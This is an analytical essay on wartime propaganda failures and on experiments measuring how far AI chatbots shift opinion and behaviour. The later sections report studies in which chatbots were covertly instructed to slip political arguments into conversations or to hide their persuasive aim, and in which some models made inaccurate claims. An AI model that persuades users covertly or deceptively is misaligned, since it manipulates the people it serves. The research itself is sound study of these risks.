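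Churchill ended the campaign on 23 July, twelve days after it began. According to Hansard (1940), he told the Commons that the idea had looked less attractive in black and white and had passed into "innocuous desuetude". He also told the home secretary to review every sentence imposed for loose or defeatist talk and reduce those where the speaker had meant no harm. He did not mention that he himself had asked for stronger publicity. The Ministry of Information found that people were talking more about the affair than about that week's Budget, and that they appreciated his frankness.

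In the Lords, Lord Davies asked whether the government could recover the cost from the salaries of those responsible. According to Hansard (1940), the government admitted that the phrase "certainly did not have the desired effect". It declined to dock anyone's pay and could not say what the advertisements had cost, because they were part of a wider campaign.

The prosecutions probably did much more of the damage than the advertisements. The best evidence is an inquiry that Home Intelligence commissioned into how much feeling the campaign had aroused. The Ministry of Information circulated the results in Whitehall on 26 July. Fewer than 10 per cent of workers in a large aircraft factory and fewer than 5 per cent of people in a village had heard of the Silent Column, so few of them could have resented it. The prosecutions, however, were a general topic of conversation.

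One factory and one village are a small sample, and the Ministry of Information had an obvious interest in finding that its campaign was not to blame. Some people may also have heard Cooper's message without remembering its name. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the Ministry's report, a few days earlier, of "vigorous protests from all classes" in London. Home Intelligence's contacts may have mistaken controversy in the press for widespread public anger.

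The Silent Column may even have achieved its narrow aim. The Newcastle office reported that rumours had largely diminished, the Cambridge office saw evidence that the campaign had checked irresponsible talk, and workers at a factory in Mitcham were speaking less freely. But nobody counted rumours, and frightened people would also have stopped repeating them to anyone who might report to the government. Even if talk did decline, the campaign lost the government the trust of people who had already supported it.

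Fox argues that the campaign had an unintended benefit, because people who complained about it were reminding one another of the freedoms they were fighting for. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with any measure of morale from the time. The Ministry went back to Fougasse and to the slogan "Keep the Enemy in the Dark". Mass-Observation had noticed that people usually assumed a direct appeal was meant for somebody else. The older "Keep It Dark" posters avoided this by addressing the reader as a clever person who knew secrets, and Fougasse avoided it by making people laugh. Humour had a drawback, though, since people enjoyed "Be like Dad, Keep Mum" without taking it seriously.

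### Explanations and exhortations

These failures led the Ministry of Information to conclude, in its review of October 1941, that the public "will listen to and accept explanations when it will not accept exhortations". The Ministry added that people always noticed when someone was talking down to them. During the Silent Column affair, Home Intelligence had already reported that people needed someone to explain the new laws and regulations, but did not need to be urged to be calm or cheerful.

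Nobody had tested the rule, and explanations and exhortations tended to come from different people. Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, whose broadcast on the air war was widely appreciated that July, had a friendly, determined voice, while the exhortations came from an unpopular ministry during a wave of prosecutions. People can also accept an explanation without acting on it. The American recruits who watched "The Battle of Britain" learned its facts but were hardly more willing to fight. The safest reading is that explanation avoids the resentment that exhortation provokes, which is useful even if it doesn't make people braver.

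Leaving out facts also backfired, because it made people suspicious of whatever the government announced next. In June 1940 German aircraft sank the troopship *Lancastria* off France, killing thousands, and the government suppressed the news for more than five weeks. During that time survivors told the story in Plymouth, people in Leeds heard that 3,000 men were lost, and German radio reported the sinking. The government released the news after an American newspaper had published it, and Home Intelligence then found people asking how many other ships had gone down. Bulletins also played down air-raid damage, so the monthly casualty figures came as a shock, and some Londoners thought the real numbers were far higher.

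### Stalingrad

Germany's leaders made the same mistake on a much larger scale. On 8 November 1942 Hitler told an audience in Munich that Germany held Stalingrad apart from "a few small pockets". Fifteen days later Soviet forces surrounded the German army there, and the German press did not report it. The German Propaganda Archive's *Stalingrad Press Coverage* translates a Vienna newspaper's coverage from the following weeks. On 16 January 1943 the newspaper said that the German leadership had always been in control and had completely succeeded in holding the summer's gains. A week later it described the troops in Stalingrad as "surrounded by the enemy on all sides". When the battle ended, the press presented the soldiers as heroes who had fought to the last, without mentioning the 110,000 who had surrendered.

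Hitler's optimism had persuaded many Germans. The historian Alexandra Lohse, in *Prevail Until the Bitter End*, describes SD reports from the autumn of 1942 in which large sections of the population expected imminent victory in the east. Goebbels worried that Hitler was encouraging illusions. According to Lohse, the public mood was sombre by 30 January, the tenth anniversary of Hitler's appointment as chancellor. In early February the SD found people asking why nobody had relieved or evacuated the army, and how officials could have called the situation secure only a few months earlier.

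The loss of an entire army would have shaken confidence whatever the newspapers had printed, and there is no comparison group of Germans who received honest news. But the second question was about the claims themselves, which suggests that the claims made the shock worse. Germans also had other reasons for losing trust. An SD report of November 1943, translated by GHDI (1943), a collection of German historical documents, found criticism of the leadership in "wide circles of the population" and said that trust depended above all on sharing the burdens of war fairly. People resented exceptions and "back doors" for the privileged.

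The regime did better when it addressed a question people were asking. Thousands of families did not know whether their men were dead or prisoners, and the Soviet Union gave out little information. On 14 February, the propagandist Schwarz van Berk (1943) wrote about their uncertainty in *The Uncertain Casualty List*, and the SD found that readers received the article well. SD reporting had limits, but this finding fits the British rule about explanation.

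### Japan's communiqués

The Japanese public learned about the war at sea from the communiqués of Imperial General Headquarters, the joint command of the army and navy. Some of them bore little relation to the battles:

| Battle and type of loss | Announced | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Midway, June 1942: Japanese carriers sunk | 1, with another damaged | 4 |
| Midway, June 1942: American carriers sunk | 2 | 1 |
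| Off Formosa, October 1944: American carriers sunk | 11 | 0 |

The navy knew the truth about its losses at Midway and isolated wounded survivors to keep it secret. The Formosa figures began as an honest mistake by inexperienced pilots, many of whom had attacked at night, and their superiors accepted what they wanted to hear. The navy soon had grounds to doubt the figures but did not tell the army. The propaganda thus misled the army's leaders, who decided to fight a major battle on the Philippine island of Leyte partly because they believed the American fleet was crippled.

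It seems to have worked on the public for a long time. In the Bombing Survey's interviews, hardly any Japanese civilians said they had first doubted victory during the two years after Midway. Home Intelligence's 1941 review suggests why. It found that the press in Britain was much more influential on foreign affairs than on events at home, because people could not check foreign news against their own experience. People in Tokyo could not check aircraft carrier losses for themselves, but from November 1944 they could see American bombers overhead, and doubt spread quickly after that.

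By then, most people could probably see that the war was going badly without catching the government in a lie. In *Japan in War and Peace* (1993), the historian John Dower used police files on rumours and graffiti to show that private hostility to the authorities had been growing, but the files cannot separate hostility caused by false news from hostility caused by hunger and grief. The record therefore shows that the communiqués stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence that they left morale lower than honest news would have. In Japan, "an Imperial General Headquarters announcement" still means an official statement that nobody should believe.

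### Progress in Vietnam

In the summer of 1967, American newspapers were calling the war in Vietnam a stalemate. President Lyndon Johnson's staff set out to persuade the public that the United States was winning. A White House group gave reporters encouraging statistics, and in November Johnson brought home the American commander, General William Westmoreland, who told the National Press Club that "the end begins to come into view".

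The campaign also affected what the government was willing to count. That August, Westmoreland's headquarters resisted the CIA's higher estimate of enemy strength. His deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned that reporters would seize on the larger number, which would undercut the "image of success" the command had been projecting.

At first the campaign seemed to work. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought their side was making progress rose from about a third in July to about half at the end of the year. At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in South Vietnam and broke into the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon. The share who saw progress fell back to about a third in February. Johnson's approval rating fell from 48 per cent in January to 36 per cent in March.

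Support for the war changed much less. Gallup found that 45 per cent of Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake in December, 46 per cent in early February and 49 per cent in March. John Mueller argued in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that support had been declining since 1965 as casualties accumulated, and that Tet hardly altered the trend. An attack on that scale might have destroyed optimism even if officials had promised nothing. The polls cannot rule this out, but Johnson's rating fell more sharply than support for the war, as one would expect if the public held him responsible for a false forecast.

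The Tet attackers suffered enormous losses and failed to hold the towns, so officials had good reason to call the offensive a military defeat for the enemy. But their audience had heard the same officials forecast success ten weeks earlier, and an exaggerated claim can make a later, truer one harder to believe.

### The reaction against First World War propaganda

The damage from an exaggeration can outlast the war. In 1915 a British committee under Lord Bryce published an account of German atrocities in Belgium, based on about 1,200 statements from unnamed witnesses who had not testified under oath. In 1917 British newspapers reported that the Germans were boiling down soldiers' corpses for fat. The British foreign secretary accepted in 1925 that the corpse story had no foundation, and Arthur Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) made it a standard example of official lying.

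America's Committee on Public Information had its own embarrassments. It published documents that supposedly showed Lenin and Trotsky were German agents, but the diplomat George Kennan later proved they were forgeries. One of its advertisements asked Americans to report anyone who "spreads pessimistic stories" to the Justice Department, much as the Silent Column would later ask Britons to write down what they overheard. Its chairman, George Creel, called his memoir *How We Advertised America* (1920), and readers who already felt that someone had sold them a war could take the title as an admission.

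*Why We Fight* (Virginia, 2014), a US Navy officer's thesis on American war propaganda, says the reaction began around 1920. Some American critics wanted to teach citizens to reason better, and others wanted to teach them to recognise propagandists' tricks. Both groups worked in the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in 1937. That year about seven in ten Americans told Gallup that entering the First World War had been a mistake. When Gallup asked in 1939 why the country had entered the war, about a third blamed propaganda and selfish interests.

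Those answers grouped propaganda with bankers and arms makers, whom a Senate committee had spent two years investigating. The peace settlement and the Depression had also disappointed people, and nobody can say how much of the reaction Creel's office caused. The reaction had weakened by early 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe and only about four in ten still called the earlier war a mistake.

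A more serious charge is that the atrocity stories made people doubt early reports of the Holocaust. The connection is explicit in a few cases. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers in Poland. The reports reminded him of the corpse story, which he called "a grotesque lie" that had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. Britain and the United States then removed the mention of gas chambers from a joint declaration. Deborah Lipstadt's *Beyond Belief* (1986) found similar caution among American journalists, who often put reports of mass murder on inside pages.

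In January 1943 Gallup asked Americans about a report that the Germans had killed two million Jews. Just under half thought it was true, and more than a quarter thought it was a rumour. But people had reasons for disbelief besides the memory of 1914–18, including antisemitism and the scale of the crime, which was unlike anything they had known. Officials also had other reasons for silence. A Ministry of Information planning paper of July 1941 had recommended that horror stories deal with "indisputably innocent people" and not with Jews. The memory of 1914–18 clearly influenced some people in important positions, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason the reports had so little effect.

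Invented atrocity stories also made people doubt real German crimes in the First World War itself. John Horne and Alan Kramer, in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), established that German troops had deliberately killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France.

### Liberty Bonds and the voters

Most delayed harms are hard to measure because nobody recorded how much propaganda each person received. Liberty Bonds, which the American government sold to the public during the First World War, are an exception. In *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship* (2020), the economist Eric Hilt and the political scientist Wendy Rahn compared bond ownership with voting, county by county.

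The Liberty Bond drives had presented the bonds as a patriotic duty and an exceptionally safe investment, and many buyers had never owned a security before. The government would eventually repay the full price, but anyone who needed the money sooner had to sell at the market price. After the war, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. A $50 bond at 4.25 per cent paid about $2.13 a year. Once investors could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, they would pay only about $42.50 for that income (2.125 ÷ 0.05, treating the payments as permanent). In mid-1920, many Liberty Bonds did sell for around 85 cents on the dollar.

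Hilt and Rahn estimated that counties with higher rates of bond ownership turned further against the Democrats, who had sold the bonds, in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924. They attribute the 1920 swing to owners' losses under a Democratic president, and the 1924 swing to the bonds' recovery under a Republican one after interest rates fell.

Counties that bought many bonds differed from others in wealth and many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Resentment is another possible cause, because local committees had bullied people into subscribing. Voters who remembered that could have punished the Democrats in both elections even if they knew nothing about bond prices. Either way, a drive that looked successful in 1918 seems to have lost the governing party votes two years later. The Treasury eventually learned from the price falls. The savings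 bonds it sold to small buyers in the Second World War could not lose market value, because the government fixed in advance what it would pay for them.

### What routine monitoring could catch

Home Intelligence detected the trouble with the Silent Column within a week because people were annoyed immediately and said so. The problem with "Your Courage" was just as easy to identify. People feel an insult as soon as they read it, and a daily or weekly report, a newspaper or an angry MP can alert a minister while there is still time to withdraw the advertisement.

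False assurances look like successes until events expose them. In the autumn of 1942 the SD reported high public confidence in Germany, and in late 1967 Gallup found that more Americans believed the United States was making progress in Vietnam. An official who judged the assurances by those findings would have issued more of them. Only someone who compared the assurances with events at the front could have seen the problem, and that was not the job of the people measuring opinion. Once the news broke, monitoring could describe the damage quickly, but nobody could take back what Hitler or Westmoreland had said.

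The slowest harms appeared when no one was looking for them. Creel's committee had closed before bond prices reached their low and long before the public turned against the war. Even a permanent office would have had trouble detecting these harms through weekly reports, because a loss of trust over ten years barely shows from one week to the next. It was about a century before Hilt and Rahn found the effect on voting, and they could do so only because county figures for bond sales had survived to be matched with election returns.

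## How far can AI move opinion and behaviour?

Researchers who study AI persuasion nearly always have a control group, which wartime ministries rarely did, and their experiments are far larger than the US Army's tests of its films. Since December 2024 they have had tens of thousands of people talk with chatbots instructed to change their minds. But nearly all the participants were paid volunteers discussing peacetime politics in text, and most gave their final answer minutes after the conversation ended.

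### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side.

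The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the underlying model | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on opinion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
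| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a chatbot's replies would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

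The small gain from tailoring is only some reassurance for people worried about how much a government knows about its citizens, because the models were given at most a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A state that holds tax, health and benefit records knows much more, so the result may not apply to it.

The more persuasive versions usually made more checkable claims per conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to recast the issue in terms of the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to persuade. These findings fit Home Intelligence's untested rule that the public would accept explanations but not exhortations.

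Fact-checking showed that about 81 per cent of all the models' claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

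The false claims do not seem to have caused the change in opinion. When the team told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. A government that insisted on accuracy might therefore lose little persuasive power. But officials who chose replies only by how far they moved opinion would probably get more false claims without asking for them. Merton saw the same danger in judging war bond appeals only by their results.

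Later experiments also suggest that facts matter, but that the number of claims matters less than it seemed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but much less when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief cut the number of claims by about a third but made no detectable difference to the effect.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that instructing models to use information could make them less persuasive. The instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13 and GPT-5's from 20 to 11, but slightly increased the effects of Claude and Grok models. Without the instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to do something specific, such as calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations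 with such appeals. The appeals may not have caused the larger changes, since a chatbot might suggest action mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

### Chatbots against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

The wartime bond surveys suggested that a personal request worked better than publicity. A conversation with a chatbot has a similar advantage. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversing with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

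To find out how chatbots compare with skilled people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a human or an AI. In the experiments on British policy issues, the persuaders had these effects, compared with a chat about something non-political:

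| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small and could have been due to chance.

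The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

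People were poor at noticing when the extra claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. This is worrying because false assurances in wartime also looked successful until events exposed them. A ministry that tested an inaccurate chatbot on the public might find that it persuaded people without discovering that it had misinformed them.

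The contest also favoured the AI in some ways. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, and they had to use text, whereas canvassers normally work face to face. A war bond volunteer was often a neighbour or workmate who would remember a refusal. Text conversations between strangers lack that social pressure, so the results do not show that a chatbot would have sold more bonds than a volunteer asking in person.

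Chatbots have also become more persuasive than political advertisements, at least among people who agree to talk to them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbots raised support by 20 points, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5.

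On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault stopped the advertisement from appearing, so the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from the researchers' earlier study. Neither comparison adjusted for how long people spent with each format. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

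People's choice of candidate can be harder to change than their views on a policy. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved Canadians and Poles about 10 points during their 2025 elections. People in a country at war may hold their views about the enemy at least as firmly as Americans held theirs about Trump. If so, the policy experiments would overstate how far a wartime government could shift opinion.

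### Do people act on what a chatbot tells them?

The Army's films taught recruits a great deal but hardly changed their willingness to fight. Chatbots have had more success in getting people to act, although the actions were much easier than fighting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

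The versions that changed opinion most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinion but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the methods raised it by 23.7.

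Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Cartwright had found a similar gap between approving of war bonds and buying them. The wartime distinction between knowledge and motivation therefore still seems to apply to persuasion by AI. Facts can change people's opinions, but getting sympathisers to act requires asking them and making it easy to respond.

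Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how well AI and human canvassers persuaded people to donate. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with participants who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

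These results are the best evidence that a chatbot could help a government with cooperative goals, such as getting people who already favour vaccination to book an appointment. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away pennies they had just received. During the war, the Treasury asked workers to put a tenth of their income into bonds, and the Army asked recruits about risking their lives. Morale also depends on sustained effort, which none of these experiments tested.

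### Eight weeks of hints against one open conversation

A government might hope to persuade people covertly by slipping its views into an assistant they already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built assistant.

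For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue briefly against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

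The gap arose partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity does not explain the whole gap, however. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the argument, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation had only 54 words in the sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

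Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation were far more likely to recognise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it persuaded them much more. Sustained argument seems to matter more than secrecy, though the experiment was an imperfect test of secrecy because participants had agreed beforehand that they might see persuasive material.

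Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that labelling a persuasive chatbot as AI did not reduce its effect, but showing people its instructions halved it. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot with different notices. It shifted their views by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying it was AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

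In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) obtained a similar reduction of 48 per cent among 3,208 Americans. They used only a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present one side. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. The results may not conflict, because the estimate in *Just the Facts* was imprecise enough to allow for a loss of about 6 points out of 11. A warning may also weaken arguments against a conspiracy theory less, because more of the evidence supports them.

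Disclosure can turn people against a government's campaign as well as make it less persuasive. People who saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured heavier penalties for it. But those instructions included an order to conceal the chatbot's purpose. A health service that announced "this assistant will encourage you to have your children immunised" might lose less influence and goodwill, and the experiment cannot show how much of the reaction was to the concealment.

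### How long do the effects last?

Most of the effect of a conversation disappears within weeks. Two experiments come close to the goal of national unity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, and they felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reported that AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in an experiment and that the effects persisted for a month. Other follow-ups measured how much remained:

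| Experiment | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards Republicans (*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*) | Full effect | About 21% of it after one week |
| British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Full effect | 36 to 42% of it after one month |
| College fees for immigrants (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
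| British policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Gifts to Save the Children (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Human persuaders' effects also faded, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4 in the 2026 experiments, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. None of the follow-ups in the table shows a sleeper effect like the one Hovland's team reported.

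A government that wanted a lasting change would therefore have to repeat the conversation. It is unknown whether each repetition would add to the effect. The covert campaign's effect did not grow over eight weeks, but most people encountered its argument rarely or never.

### How many people must have the conversation?

An open conversation persuades far better than a covert campaign, but only the people who have it. If no one else changes their mind, the effect on the whole population is the effect per conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one. To match the covert campaign's 1 point on the ballot question, with an open conversation worth 21 points:

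21 × share = 1, so share = 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 per cent.

About one person in 21 would need to have the open conversation to match the covert estimate. The figure is rough because that estimate is very uncertain. Its interval includes zero, which would require no open conversations, and reaches 3.7 points, which would require about 18 per cent of people to have one. The more precise results in standard deviations give a share of about 9 per cent (0.034 ÷ 0.36).

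The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation. If 40 per cent of it lasted a month, as in the other policy experiments, 8.4 points would remain. The conversations would then have to reach about 12 per cent of the population to match a covert effect of 1 point, assuming the covert effect did not fade.

If a chatbot conversation moved the vote among participants by 21 points, one person in 21 would have to take part to shift the national vote by one point, and that many people would be hard to recruit. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. If a whole country responded at that rate, the same effect would shift the national vote by about 0.2 of a point.

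The same researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot keeps all of it. The typical expert they consulted thought an advertisement would keep about 14 per cent. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

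### What if people could not avoid it?

A state has ways to reach people that a political campaign lacks. It could make a conversation with an AI assistant part of a school lesson, require benefit claimants to talk to one before submitting a form, or make its own assistant the default on public websites and phones. If 60 per cent of adults had an open conversation with the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, the ballot result would move by 12.6 points (0.6 × 21). About 5 points might remain after a month, which would still be enough to decide many referendums.

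The effect in practice would probably be smaller. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it, and their participants volunteered and were paid. None of the experiments tested mandatory conversations, and the Army's experience with its films showed that people who are required to watch something are not always easy to motivate.

A default assistant most resembles the covert experiment, because people would use it to write letters or plan meals and would seldom bring up politics. The experiment ran in the months before the 2026 midterm elections, yet only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the researchers' platform were about them. A government could make its assistant raise politics more often, but users would be more likely to notice, and those with an alternative might leave.

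A benefits office can choose the subject and make people stay, so it could hold something closer to the open conversation. But claimants who fear losing their benefits have a strong reason to agree with whatever the assistant says. Officials might then record a large change of opinion that never happened, much as white interviewers in Memphis heard more patriotic answers from Black residents than Black interviewers did. Compulsion could also cause resentment, as the prosecutions for defeatist talk did in 1940.

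The closest evidence for schools is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some people a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable version improved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, though the subjects and comparison groups differed. Setting the topic seems to solve much of the problem of reaching people, even if nobody tells them which way the assistant leans.

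Schools can also repeat a lesson for years, as they did in Nazi Germany, where the regime allowed no competing view. An eight-week experiment on adults who could read anything they liked cannot show how an AI tutor would affect pupils under those conditions.

### What happens when opponents use AI too?

In the experiments described here, each person heard only one side, but a government's opponents could use chatbots too. If both sides' conversations were equally effective and cancelled each other out, the advantage would go to the side that reached more people. At 21 points per voter reached, a government that reached 60 per cent of voters while the opposition reached 5 per cent would gain 0.55 × 21, or about 11.6 points.

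Conversations with opposing chatbots may not fully cancel each other out. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people 26 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage or lower college fees for immigrants, but only 12 points when it argued against them. Two parties using the same model might therefore get different results. The difference could also come from the audiences, since each chatbot argued only with people who disagreed with its position.

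Competition could help the side with the stronger case, though the best evidence for this is indirect. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) measured how well political arguments survived as AI models passed them on to one another. One weak argument for a development scored 0.34 for fidelity when it was passed on alone and 0.14 when it was passed on with rival arguments, while a strong argument about free speech rose from 0.18 to 0.27. The paper compares this with a 2007 finding by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones mainly when the two compete. But a "strong" argument in this research is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true.

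If every side relies on the same few models, the companies that make them gain power too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that could give the companies orders would have the same power over its opponents.

A government could also remove competing messages altogether. The closest historical evidence of what might follow is the German radio study, in which a month of Nazi control of radio was enough to undo the effect of the Weimar Republic's broadcasts.

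## What does AI change in measuring the public mood?

Home Intelligence said it worked too hastily to put exact numbers on opinion. A language model can count complaints within hours, or fill in a questionnaire thousands of times as different citizens. But besides faster methods, wartime officials needed independent sources to check against each other, informants who resembled the whole public, and staff who were free to report bad news.

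### Testing a message on synthetic respondents

In January 2021 the British government published a poster telling people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women teaching children and cleaning, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. People took it as a message about who does the housework, and the government withdrew it within days. *Before It Goes Public*, a September 2026 article by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses this episode to explain why the agency built an app called Echo. The app tests draft announcements on synthetic respondents, AI personas asked to answer as members of the public would.

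An officer pastes a draft, with any pictures, into Echo, and several personas react to it. The agency based them on transcripts of real focus groups so that their replies reflect things Singaporeans have said rather than the model's stereotypes. In one trial, the team gave Echo a Budget announcement of S$2 billion over three years towards pay rises for workers earning up to S$3,000 a month. The small business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulation and the effect on staffing. A "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. A clearer sentence about the help available might satisfy the business owner, but better wording can't answer the intellectual's question, which is about the policy itself.

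GovTech Singapore warns that "these personas do not represent public opinion" and that they produce hypotheses, not conclusions. It wants officers to bring better questions to focus groups, not to hold fewer groups. The Budget example supports that caution. Employers had already raised the business owner's concerns in earlier focus groups, so Echo mainly repeated them for the officer. That is useful because focus groups can take months to run and one agency may never see another's findings. But the transcripts cannot contain a grievance that arose last week. A tool like Echo might well have flagged the problem with "your" and "us" in the Ministry of Information's 1939 poster. It would have been less likely to predict the anger about the Silent Column, which came mostly from prosecutions that were happening at the time.

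### How well do synthetic respondents predict real people?

The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real Americans from an election survey and asked it to answer as they would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the synthetic answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is the highest possible.

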